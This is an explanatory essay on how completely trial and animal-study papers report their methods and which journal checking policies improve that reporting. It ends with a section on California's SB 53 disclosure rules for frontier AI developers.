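The addiction trials reported 19.2 of the 31 items on average, or 62%. In *Facelift Randomized Controlled Trials Compliance With CONSORT Checklist*, the average was 56%. These averages combine items that nearly everyone reports with items that most authors omit:

| Item | Addiction trials | Facelift trials |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the treatments | 99% | 100% |
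| Funding | 98% | 90% |
| How the authors generated the random sequence | 63% | 40% |
| Registration number | 45% | 20% |
| How they chose the sample size | 39% | 50% |
| Allocation concealment | 32% | 50% |
| Where to find the protocol | 9% | 30% |

Authors nearly always describe what they did to the patients, but they much less often report the details readers need to judge whether the result is biased. Among the addiction trials, only 32% reported who was blinded and how, and only 34% reported all important harms.

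Low reporting of registration and protocols also leaves readers without a second source that could reveal undisclosed facts, such as an outcome dropped from the paper. The 9% figure for protocols may make reporting look worse than it was, because CONSORT asks for a protocol's location only if one is available, and some of these trials may have had none to share.

A missing item is not proof of poor methods, since some researchers will have concealed the allocation properly and forgotten to say so. But readers cannot assume that unreported methods were sound. In Dechartres and colleagues' analysis of trials from 2011–2014, reviewers judged the concealment inadequate in 11.6% of the trials where it was not rated unclear.

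Animal research started from a lower level. Ten years after the first version of ARRIVE, 30–40% of publications reported randomisation, about 20% blinding, and fewer than 10% a sample size calculation, according to *Value of preclinical systematic reviews and meta-analyses in pediatric research*. *Machine perfusion of the liver and in vivo animal models*, a review of animal experiments on preserving donor livers, found that reporting of most items had improved since ARRIVE appeared, but the average paper scored 38.4 out of 78 and none reached the maximum.

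Reviews that use the 2020 version of ARRIVE suggest that the same gaps persist, though some include papers from before 2020 and none compares endorsing journals with others. *Targeting strategies with lipid vectors for nucleic acid supplementation therapy* covers 32 reports on Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and found that more than 80% failed to report randomisation and more than 80% failed to report blinding. All 58 melanoma studies in *Reshaping the Battlefield* described the study design and outcome measures, but only 41% fully described the animals. Orthodontic research looks better on sample size calculations. *Still to ARRIVE at adequate reporting of orthodontic studies involving animal models* found that 32% of 384 studies from 2018 to 2023 lacked one, far below the 90% or more implied by the earlier figures, but the fields and scoring methods differ too much to attribute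 the difference to the new guideline.

Every study reviewed in *Extracellular Vesicles Are Associated With Biological, Mechanical, and Structural Tendon Healing Metrics* came out after 2018, so the researchers could have followed ARRIVE from the start. Reporting did not improve significantly with the year of publication. Blinding and the criteria for including or excluding animals were inadequately reported, although both are among ARRIVE's ten essential items.

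## Which ways of enforcing a checklist work

Besides endorsing a guideline, journals can ask authors for a completed checklist, give them tools that make the guideline easier to follow, or have someone check the manuscript against it. Randomised trials have tested all three approaches, so the results aren't skewed by the tendency of better journals to adopt stricter policies. Asking for a checklist made little difference. Among manuscripts under review at a journal, the clearest improvement came in a small trial in which an expert looked for missing items and asked the authors to add them.

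### Asking authors for a checklist

The IICARus trial tested the simplest policy, which is to ask authors for a completed checklist. Hair and colleagues ran it at PLOS ONE, which encouraged authors to follow ARRIVE but did not require a checklist. Between March and June 2015, they randomly assigned 1,689 submitted manuscripts on animal experiments to the usual process or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. The journal told authors in the second group to give the page on which each item appeared, and warned that the manuscript could not advance without the form. If authors did not return it, staff sent one reminder and then let the manuscript through anyway. Nobody compared the checklists with the manuscripts. The authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial, so they had no reason to take extra care because of it.

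The team scored the 672 manuscripts that the journal accepted, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. None reported everything, and the median manuscript met 36.8% of the applicable subitems in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference of about one subitem in 38. The only subitem to improve by a statistically significant amount was the description of the animals' husbandry, which was adequate in 52.1% of control manuscripts and 74.1% of checklist manuscripts.

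Husbandry may be the easiest item to fix. A laboratory knows its light cycle and can add it in half a sentence without making the study look weaker to reviewers. Researchers who never calculated a sample size can only admit that they didn't. The trial did not test this explanation.

The study could also have missed smaller gains. The team had planned for enough manuscripts to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single subitem, and its strict correction for the number of comparisons made smaller differences harder to detect. In a looser analysis without significance tests, 41.5% of manuscripts in the checklist group reported whether animals had been assigned at random, against 29.1% in the control group. Sample size calculations appeared in 7.6% of the checklist group and 3.5% of the control group. The groups barely differed in how often they reported blinded assessment of the results (19.2%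 and 18.8%) or excluded animals (14.5% and 12.6%). The request may therefore have prompted some authors to mention randomisation, but most still did not.

The policy also slowed the journal down. Manuscripts in the checklist group spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six, and waited a median of 13 days instead of nine for an academic editor.

Stricter instructions to authors can fail in the same way if nobody enforces them. In 2016 and 2018, the American Physiological Society added required and strongly encouraged reporting practices to the instructions of the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, after an audit criticised the journal's papers. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* later audited 580 papers from 2019 and 2020. Several practices had stayed the same or worsened, and 40% of the papers did not define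 a threshold for statistical significance.

### How accurate completed checklists are

Of the 332 manuscripts in the IICARus checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist. If a submitted form were a good sign of complete reporting, these manuscripts should have been far more complete than those in the control group. For most items they were not:

| What authors should report | Control group | Manuscripts with a completed checklist |
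|---|---|---|
| Husbandry | 52.1% | 74.8% |
| Excluded animals | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| Randomisation and blinding | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| How they chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Primary and secondary outcomes | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Characteristics and health of the animals | 0.3% | 0% |

A manuscript whose authors completed a checklist still has about a 92% chance of not adequately explaining the number of animals.

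The figures show that a journal that only counts submitted forms learns very little about the manuscripts. The table does not measure how many authors made false claims, because Hair and colleagues did not analyse what the authors had written on the forms, and some may have stated honestly that an item was missing. The scoring was also strict.

Checking whether a checklist's entries are true requires comparing them with the paper. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, did this for 12 randomly chosen trials in *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE*. These journals require a CONSORT checklist and publish it with the paper. Six of the 12 trials needed one of CONSORT's extensions, which are additional checklists for particular treatments or designs, such as randomising whole clinics instead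 of patients. None of the six used the right extension, although all the extensions had been available for years.

For the other six trials, the team compared the authors' checklist entries with their papers on six important items. Only one checklist matched its paper completely. The worst discrepancies were about the random sequence and how it was concealed. In one case, the authors claimed to have reported how they concealed the allocation. Their paper said they had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one blindly for each participant. A reader cannot tell from this whether the staff kept the assignment hidden until treatment began.

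Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors may misunderstand what an item requires. The item on blinding in the 2010 checklist began with "if done", so researchers who ran an unblinded trial could conclude that they had nothing to report. Editors may also find a completed form reassuring and look less closely at the text. Because the page numbers on the form go out of date during review and typesetting, the team proposes that authors update them before publication and that editors use this step as a reminder to check the key items.

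Six papers are too few to estimate an error rate. One accurate checklist out of six is statistically compatible with a true share of accurate checklists from under 1% to about 64%. The team also rated an entry as only partly consistent if the information was in the paper but not where the authors had said it was, so some discrepancies were not missing items. The study does show that false entries can get past authors, reviewers and editors at journals that require the form.

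### Tools that help authors write

Authors usually complete a checklist when they are ready to submit a manuscript, so several teams have tried to give them the guideline earlier or in a more convenient form.

The most favourable result comes from a writing exercise. *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) tested software called COBWEB with 41 master's and doctoral students, each given the protocol of a different real trial. The students had four hours to write six parts of a methods section. For three parts, chosen at random, COBWEB displayed the relevant CONSORT item above the text box, with bullet points on what to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, the students had only an empty text box.

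Assessors looked for key facts from the protocol in each part and scored it from 0 to 10, without knowing which parts the students had written with the tool. The average was 7.1 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.7). The gain was largest for the trial's design (8.1 against 2.7) and for randomisation (8.4 against 4.6). The tool made no clear difference for blinding or outcomes, which the students described fairly well without it.

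The exercise suggests that people write more completely when given precise prompts, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The students had the full protocol, two supervisors in the room and no reason to play down a weakness in the trial. The prompts also closely matched what the assessors looked for, while students without the tool did not even see the CONSORT item.

WebCONSORT, a tool for real authors, did less well. The website combined the main CONSORT checklist with the extensions relevant to a particular trial. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, tested it at 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist. When editors requested a revision, they also asked authors to use the website, which randomly gave them either the customised checklist and a flow diagram generator or only the generator.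 The checklist came with instructions to report the items and submit the form to the editor.

The team scored the revised manuscripts on ten important CONSORT items and five for each relevant extension. Authors with the customised checklist reported 51% of the items on average and the others 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 10). Cobo and González (2016) point out in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* that the trial was designed to detect an improvement of 15 points. The interval excludes a gain that large, but not a modest one.

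Both authors and journals had trouble classifying manuscripts. The trial randomised 324 manuscripts, but the team excluded 127, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials. Among the remaining 197, more than a fifth of the authors chose an extension that did not apply or missed one that did. Hopewell and colleagues suggest that the combined checklist may have been too long, that it lacked instructions for each item, and that revision may be too late to introduce a checklist. They did not measure how many authors returned the form, so the trial cannot show whether authors ignored the checklist or used it badly.

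The GoodReports trial (GRReaT) gave authors help at an earlier stage. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in an earlier pilot study, a checklist just before submission did little. Only five of 20 authors added information to their methods section after completing the checklist. Those five went from reporting 63% of the items to 74%, an average gain of about three percentage points across all 20 if the others changed nothing.

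For the main trial, the team recruited 130 authors who were starting to write up a health study. Half received a Word template that listed the relevant guideline's items under each heading and linked to explanations and examples. The others received only a recommendation of which guideline to use. All 130 could have experts check their finished manuscript for free, but 72% dropped out or sent nothing the team could use.

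In the 37 manuscripts that remained, authors with the template reported 57% of the items completely, compared with 50% for authors without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 18 percentage points, so the template could have been useless or very helpful. The authors who finished may also differ from those who gave up, and random assignment can no longer correct for this.

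Every author who finished received a report from the experts on the missing and incomplete items. Of the 19 authors who answered the follow-up survey, 18 had received this report before submitting to a journal. All 18 said they had changed their manuscript in response, six of them "a lot". The team did not compare the versions, and authors who were pleased with the feedback may have been more likely to reply.

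### An expert who compares the manuscript with the guideline

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested feedback of this kind at *BMJ Open*, which already requires a CONSORT checklist with submissions of randomised trials. They took 24 manuscripts that had come with a completed checklist and that the editors had sent out for peer review, and randomly assigned half to an additional check.

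The checker was a doctoral student with a background in statistics who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years. He concentrated on eight CONSORT items that readers need in order to judge a trial's risk of bias, and used the authors' checklist to find where the manuscript covered each one. He wrote a report with a specific request for every gap. For example, if a manuscript called the trial double-blind without further detail, he asked the authors to state who was blinded and quoted a good example from CONSORT's explanatory document. The editor sent this report to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

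Two senior researchers scored the manuscripts before and after revision without knowing which had received the check. They counted an item only if the manuscript adequately reported every part of it. Before review, the group that would receive the check averaged 4.35 of the eight items and the control group averaged 4.85, even though all the authors had submitted a checklist. After revision, the averages were 7.01 and 5.68. Adjusted for starting scores, the average was 1.43 items higher in the group that received the check (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58).

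The team calculated six of these final scores by formula, because the editors had rejected those manuscripts, three in each group, after the first round of review and no revised versions existed. Each received eight minus its starting score, so a manuscript that began with two items received a six. The team reasoned that a journal succeeds when it rejects a badly reported trial, but the resulting scores do not describe any text.

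The team also calculated the result under other assumptions:

| Treatment of the six rejected manuscripts | Adjusted difference, out of 8 items (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Eight minus the starting score (main analysis) | 1.43 (0.31 to 2.58) |
| Left out | 1.75 (0.80 to 2.75) |
| Best case for the check | 2.62 (1.49 to 3.65) |
| Worst case for the check | 0.03 (−1.45 to 1.63) |

The imputed scores did not create the effect, since it is larger without them. It disappears in the worst case, where the three rejected control manuscripts would have reached a perfect score and the three rejected manuscripts in the other group would not have improved at all, but that is very unlikely. Of the nine revised control manuscripts, only three improved, by one or two items each. Of the nine revised manuscripts that received the check, eight improved and six reached the maximum score.

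Leaving out the rejected manuscripts also has a weakness, because the check may have influenced which ones the editors rejected. The editors knew which manuscripts had received it and could read the expert's report before deciding. They rejected three from each group, which gives no sign of this, but an effect would be hard to detect with such small numbers.

The small sample is a bigger problem than the imputation. The interval in the main analysis runs from about a third of an item to more than two and a half items, so the check could be barely worthwhile or very effective. One person did all the checking, at one journal. The assessors scored the same eight items he had asked about, so the trial does not show whether the rest of the manuscript improved, stayed the same or got worse because the authors had less time for it.

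The check took 87 minutes per manuscript on average, or about 11 minutes per item. Manuscripts that were well reported at the start took no less time. At the time of IICARus, PLOS ONE published about 5,000 papers a year with animal experiments. If a similar check took as long for each, it would require about 7,250 hours a year, the work of about four full-time employees, and would cover only eight items. Blanco and colleagues suggest that trained editorial staff could do it. The WebCONSORT trial gives reason for doubt, since many of the manuscripts that journals entered in it were not randomised trials.

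### The checklist policy at the Nature journals

In May 2013, the Nature journals began to require a checklist from authors in the life sciences. Unlike the request in IICARus, this policy was followed by a large improvement. The main study of the policy, *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019), matched 448 articles from these journals, about half of them submitted before the change, with 448 articles on similar topics in other journals. Trained readers scored the articles after a colleague had removed the names, dates and journal titles.

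For animal experiments, the main outcome was whether an article covered randomisation, blinding, sample size and exclusions, where relevant. In the Nature journals, the number that did so rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%). In the other journals, it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. The team had hoped for 80%, a high target given that an article had to cover every relevant item.

An article passed if it stated that the researchers had not taken a measure, because the policy concerned transparency and did not oblige anyone to randomise or blind. Many authors complied in this way:

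| Topic | Nature journals: used the measure, before and after | Nature journals: addressed the topic at all, after | Other journals: addressed the topic at all, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation (with the method) | 2%, 11% | 68% | 12% |
| Blinding | 4%, 23% | 63% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 2%, 15% | 64% | 3% |

Stating that nobody was blinded informs readers but does not strengthen the experiment. Reporting of excluded animals improved less, from 14% to 31%.

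Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), in *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, found an even sharper change at *Nature* itself. They compared 20 animal studies from *Nature* with 20 from *Cell* in both 2013 and 2015. *Cell* recommended reporting much the same information but had no mandatory checklist. The share of papers that addressed randomisation rose from 15% to 85% in *Nature* and fell from 5% to 0% in *Cell*. The share that addressed blinding rose from 35% to 100% in *Nature* and from 5% to 30% in *Cell*. About half of the *Nature* papers that complied did so by stating that the researchers had not used the measure.

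Neither study was randomised, so other changes at the Nature journals could have contributed. *Two Years Later*, an article on how journals enforce ARRIVE, reports that the publisher also removed the space limits on methods sections, so authors no longer had to cut such details to save space. The comparison with other journals rules out a general trend as the main explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the extra space.

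It is also unclear how strictly the editors checked. Han and colleagues confirmed with the editors that by 2015 *Nature* sent a manuscript to reviewers only after the checklist had arrived, and asked for an updated form with every revision. Hair and colleagues describe the policy as part of an organisation-wide effort in which editors were substantially involved, and see this as the difference from their own trial. But the team behind the larger study could not obtain the authors' checklists, so it could not tell whether editors had let incomplete forms pass or had accepted descriptions that the trained readers later rejected.

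### Which step makes the difference

The five randomised trials become easier to compare if their results are all expressed in percentage points of the maximum score:

| Trial | What the authors received | Sample | Gain in completeness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IICARus | A request for a checklist that nobody checked | 672 manuscripts | 3 (difference between medians) |
| WebCONSORT | A customised checklist at revision | 197 manuscripts | 4 (−2 to 10) |
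| GRReaT | A template at the start of writing | 37 manuscripts | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| COBWEB | Prompts during a supervised exercise | 41 students | 21 (15 to 27) |
| *BMJ Open* | Specific requests from an expert | 24 manuscripts | 18 (4 to 32) |

The scores count different items, so small differences between the rows mean nothing. The large gains came where somebody supervised the writing or read the result and responded to it. Gains were small or uncertain where authors could ignore the guideline unnoticed.

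The *BMJ Open* trial provides the best evidence on what caused the gain, because authors in both groups had submitted a checklist. The groups differed only in whether an expert compared the manuscript with CONSORT and asked for what was missing, so submitting a checklist cannot explain the difference. The trial does not separate the effect of the comparison from that of the request, and doing so would be hard. Authors cannot respond to a comparison they never see, and IICARus tested roughly the other case, a general request without a comparison. Authors may also have complied because the requests came with an editor's decision on their paper, though the survey answers in GRReaT suggest that some authors will act on specific feedback without that pressure.

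Journals' experience with ethical approval supports the same conclusion. *Two Years Later* cites it as a case in which editorial action changed what authors report: most animal studies now mention approval, whereas few did some years earlier. PLOS ONE's staff check for it when a manuscript arrives. This item is easy to enforce, though, because authors normally have approval before they start and only need to mention it.

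We can therefore be fairly confident that a reader who asks for specific missing items improves reporting more than a form that nobody checks. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because it is based on one trial of 24 manuscripts and a non-randomised comparison with IICARus. The two trials used different guidelines and journals, and IICARus scored nearly five times as many items.

The main reason to doubt that such a reader is necessary comes from the Nature journals. Reporting there improved a great deal, and no one has shown whether editors systematically compared the forms with the text. The improvement may also have come from requiring authors to state whether they had taken each measure, which they can do truthfully in one sentence. A trial could settle the matter by requiring these statements from all authors and then randomising which manuscripts an editor checks.

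The form is useful even if the checking accounts for most of the benefit. The expert at *BMJ Open* relied on the authors' checklists to find the relevant passages, and a reader can still use a checklist with inaccurate ticks to find the right page.

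## Why peer reviewers miss missing items

Peer reviewers overlook most missing items, so a separate check against a reporting guideline can still be useful. In two randomised trials, emailing reviewers a list of ten items to look for made little or no difference. Readers whose only task was to work through such a list found far more missing items, although they also raised many false alarms.

### What ordinary peer review changes

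Hopewell, Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials*, compared the first and final submitted versions of 93 trial reports. The reports appeared in 2012 in the BMC series of medical journals, which endorse CONSORT and publish every version of a manuscript together with the reviewers' comments. For nearly every item, most of the gaps were still there at the end:

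| Item | Manuscripts that lacked it at submission | Gained it by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) |
| How the authors generated the random sequence | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| Sample size calculation | 41 | 9 (22%) |
| Blinding | 57 | 11 (19%) |
| Allocation concealment | 59 | 9 (15%) |
| Harms | 62 | 2 (3%) |
| Trial protocol | 85 | 1 (1%) |

The authors had revised their manuscripts a good deal in the meantime, and the median share of words they added was 20%. Reviewers were not behind all of the improvement, either. They mentioned registration in only 11 manuscripts, yet 22 gained it, so editors or the authors themselves must account for at least half of those additions. (The journals did not usually publish the editors' comments.)

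Some of the reviewers' requests made the reports worse. In two manuscripts, the authors deleted their sample size calculation after a reviewer asked them to justify the sample size. In 15, the authors added analyses at a reviewer's request but did not say that these were unplanned. At a journal that keeps its reviews private, readers would have no way to find that out.

Reviewers are not much better at finding mistakes. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two randomly chosen groups received training, one face to face and one from a self-taught package, but this had only small effects. A Cochrane review of ten studies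 of reviewer training also concludes that training may improve error detection slightly.

### Reminding reviewers what to look for

If reviewers miss omissions because they don't have the guideline in mind, a reminder should help. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. CONSORT-PR covered trial reports submitted to seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*, and SPIRIT-PR covered trial protocols submitted to *BMJ Open*.

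For half of the manuscripts, the editorial office sent reviewers an extra email listing the ten most important and most often badly reported items, with a short explanation of each. It asked them to check the manuscript for these items and request any that were missing. Two assessors then scored the published articles without knowing which group each belonged to.

| Trial | Published articles | Items reported, with reminder | Items reported, without | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
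|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-PR | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| SPIRIT-PR | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The intervals exclude a gain of more than 8.0 points for trial reports and 6.3 points for protocols. Each article had ten items, so both limits are less than one extra item per article. Speich, Schroter and colleagues (2020) assumed a rise from 56% to 70% when they planned the first trial, *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, and the result rules out a rise that large. The trials do not rule out a gain of half an item, and a journal might want even that, because the email takes almost no effort to send.

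Protocols reported fewer than half of the items, so a lack of room for improvement cannot explain the result for them. The reminder is also unlikely to have worked by getting badly reported manuscripts rejected, because the journals in CONSORT-PR accepted about 48% of the manuscripts in each group.

A bigger concern is that some reviewers may have overlooked the reminder. The team sent it in a separate email because, for technical reasons, they could not include it in the journal's own instructions to reviewers. The trials therefore tested a reminder that reviewers could ignore, and one they could not avoid might work better.

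*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a similar outcome from an earlier trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Suggesting a reporting guideline to reviewers raised a manuscript's quality score by 0.9 points (95% interval −0.3 to 2.1), while adding a statistician to the reviewers raised it by 5.5 (4.3 to 6.7).

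### Readers who only check the list

The same journal later combined the two ideas. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned 92 manuscripts to ordinary review alone or to ordinary review plus an extra review by a senior statistician. The statistician compared each manuscript in the second group with the relevant guideline and wrote to its authors about each gap. Most of the 92 manuscripts were observational studies, and only five were randomised trials. The statistician made an average of 13.5 suggestions per manuscript, and needed about 70 minutes to read each manuscript and write the suggestions.

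Three junior statisticians rated the overall quality of each manuscript's reporting from 1 to 5. Ratings rose by 0.25 points more in the group with the extra review, but the 95% interval ran from −0.05 to 0.54, so the main result is compatible with no effect. Four manuscripts in the control group had received the extra review by mistake. Counting them in the extra-review group raises the difference to 0.33 (0.03 to 0.63).

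With the extra review, 43% of manuscripts showed some improvement, compared with 20% without it. The result is in the same direction as that of the expert check at *BMJ Open*, but the interval for the difference is very wide (3 to 44 percentage points), so the trial is not strong evidence by itself.

Neither of these trials measured how many gaps the readers found. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) did. The team recruited 119 junior researchers, most of them doctors, who had never reviewed a trial report. After an online training module, each read one manuscript using COBPeer, a web tool that splits eight important CONSORT topics into specific questions. The reader had to answer yes or no to every question, and a single "no" marked the topic as incomplete. The team asked them to finish within 30 minutes.

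Two experienced systematic reviewers read the same manuscripts to establish which topics were incomplete. The team also read the journals' peer review reports and counted a topic as flagged if any peer reviewer had questioned its completeness. Each manuscript had an average of 2.5 peer reviewers.

The juniors' sensitivity for omissions, which is the share of truly incomplete topics that they flagged, was 86%. The ordinary reviewers' was 20%. Specificity, the share of adequately reported topics that a reader rightly leaves alone, was 61% for the juniors and 77% for the ordinary reviewers. The next table gives the false alarm rate, which is 100% minus the specificity:

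| Topic | Juniors: gaps found | Juniors: false alarms | Ordinary reviewers: gaps found | Ordinary reviewers: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| Random sequence | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Allocation concealment | 82% | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Blinding | 57% | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| Flow of participants | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
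| All eight topics | 86% | 39% | 20% | 23% |

The juniors were very good at checking for a registration number, which is either there or not. Their high sensitivity on harms means little, because they flagged almost every manuscript. COBPeer also counted any missing detail, whereas the systematic reviewers flagged a topic only if the gap would be a real barrier to using the trial in a review. Some of the false alarms were therefore probably real but minor gaps.

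The ordinary reviewers asked for more detail on 20% of the incomplete topics and 23% of the complete ones, so a request did not indicate that a topic was incomplete.

Chauvin and colleagues compared two groups that worked under different conditions. The juniors had training, a tool and a single task, and knew they were taking part in a study. The ordinary reviewers had to assess the whole manuscript, and nobody had specifically asked them to check its completeness. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences, but it shows that people with no reviewing experience can find most of the gaps by reading the text.

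About 40% of the topics in these manuscripts were incomplete. If authors repaired 80% of the gaps that a reader pointed out, raising detection from 20% to 86% would increase completeness by about 21 percentage points (0.40 × 0.66 × 0.80). On the same assumptions, the 2.7-point difference in CONSORT-PR would mean that the email raised detection by only about 8 percentage points. This calculation is rough. The 80% is a guess, and authors who receive many false alarms might take the other requests less seriously. Chauvin and colleagues call for a randomised trial of the process.

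### Possible explanations

Only a small part of the problem seems to come from authors ignoring reviewers' requests for missing items. In the BMC journals, reviewers commented on randomisation or blinding in 29 manuscripts, and the authors improved the text in 27 of them. At least 30 other manuscripts did not describe allocation concealment, and no reviewer commented on randomisation or blinding in any of them.

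Authors respond less well when the missing item is something they never did. Reviewers pointed out a missing sample size calculation in 13 manuscripts, and in six cases the authors either did not respond or admitted that they had not done one. In an unplanned analysis, Cobo and colleagues also found that authors followed requests based on guidelines somewhat less than ordinary requests (2.70 against 3.08 on a five-point scale). The scores in the two reminder trials cannot show whether the reviewers or the authors failed to act. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues later analysed the reviewers' reports to find the stage at which the reminder failed, in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?* (2025).

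A second explanation is that missing items are harder to notice than errors, because they leave no sentence for the reviewer to object to. Language models have similar trouble with absent text, but for peer reviewers this is conjecture. Schroter's reviewers found 29% of the planted errors, and the ordinary reviewers in Chauvin's study found 20% of the gaps. The studies used such different manuscripts and counting methods that the difference between these figures means little. Both figures are low, so reviewers also miss most problems that are visible in the text.

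Making a mismatch easier to spot does not always help, either. Speich and colleagues cite a trial by Jones and colleagues in which reviewers received the registered primary outcome, so they only had to compare it with the one in the manuscript. Published outcomes did not match the registered ones any more often.

Reviewers may also fill gaps from their own knowledge. A specialist who reads that a trial was "randomised" may picture the usual procedure and not notice that the authors never described it. The statistician at *Medicina Clínica* nearly did this in one review. He wrote that it was "implicitly understood" that the researchers had selected all consecutive patients and that all of them had agreed to take part, but he then asked the authors to say so. He was working through a guideline item on participants, which may be why he noticed his own assumption.

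That is a single example, and none of these studies measured how often reviewers make such assumptions without noticing. If it happens often, specialists should miss more than outsiders. The juniors did find more than the journals' reviewers, but they also had COBPeer. Giving the tool to both groups would be a fair test of this.

There is better evidence that reviewers see their task as judging a study's merit, and that this affects what they find. In a randomised trial by Emerson and colleagues, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a manuscript, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by an association of science editors, reports that reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference between treatments. They also gave the methods a higher score in the positive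 version, although the methods were identical. Reviewers apparently look less hard for faults when they like the result. They may also look less hard for omissions, but this is an inference, because the trial concerned errors.

Advice to reviewers encourages them to treat omissions as secondary. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, tell reviewers to note missing guideline items but suggest that these may often count as minor flaws because authors can easily fix them. They also cite a survey in which editors mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important. Reviewers in the same survey gave top priority to tasks such as judging the risk of bias. That task should lead them to check allocation concealment, yet the ordinary reviewers in Chauvin's study noticed the problem in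 only 8% of the manuscripts that described it inadequately.

The remaining explanation is that nobody is clearly responsible for comparing the manuscript with the checklist. Hirst and Altman's *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?* (2012) found that only 46% of 41 sets of instructions to reviewers mentioned reporting guidelines. Del Mar and Hoffmann note that some journals check the authors' completed checklist in the editorial office, while others expect reviewers to do it. Authors, editors and reviewers can therefore each assume that somebody else has compared the manuscript with CONSORT.

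The reminder email asked every reviewer of a manuscript to check the checklist items, but nothing happened if they all ignored it. Speich and colleagues speculate that unpaid reviewers with a high workload are unwilling to take on more, and that they may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. By contrast, the statistician at *Medicina Clínica*, the expert at *BMJ Open* and the juniors with COBPeer were each individually responsible for the checklist, and had to answer every item or write a request for every gap.

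This explanation fits the results best, but no trial has isolated it, because these readers also had more training or more time for the task than ordinary reviewers. A journal could test it by making one of a manuscript's usual reviewers responsible for the checklist and requiring an answer on each item before accepting the review.

The work involved does not seem prohibitive. Hopewell and colleagues took 15 to 20 minutes per report to check the CONSORT items in the BMC manuscripts, though writing requests to the authors would take more time. Like Blanco and colleagues, they would give the check to trained editorial staff, because reviewers are unlikely to have both the clinical and the methodological expertise to do every part of the job well.

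## What AI developers are required to disclose, and who checks

Developers publish system cards on their own websites, so no editor can hold a card back until its gaps are filled, as a journal editor can with a trial report. Fuller disclosure therefore depends on the law or on what the developer has promised. As of December 2026, California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union expects much more detail, but developers can give most of it only to the regulator. None of these rules requires developers to publish the kind of facts about each test that STREAM lists.

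### California: a summary of the risk assessment

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out what developers must disclose. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a "transparency report" with basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of:

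- the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- any other steps they took to follow the framework

A system card that contains this information counts as the transparency report.

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Much of a modern card therefore goes beyond what the law requires. OpenAI, for instance, could have omitted from its card the HealthBench results it later corrected.

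Even on catastrophic risk, the section does not specify how detailed a summary must be. Suppose a developer writes: "We tested the model for biological risk with three benchmarks and a panel of experts. It stayed below our threshold. One outside organisation took part." This arguably covers the first three points for biological risk, but it would score close to zero on STREAM because it does not name the benchmarks, report any results or describe how the model's capabilities were elicited.

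The duty to summarise results covers some omissions. A developer has probably broken the law if its framework calls for five tests and its card describes only the three that went well. The law does not clearly require the developer to mention bad results from tests outside the framework. Omitting them could still violate a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although this ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

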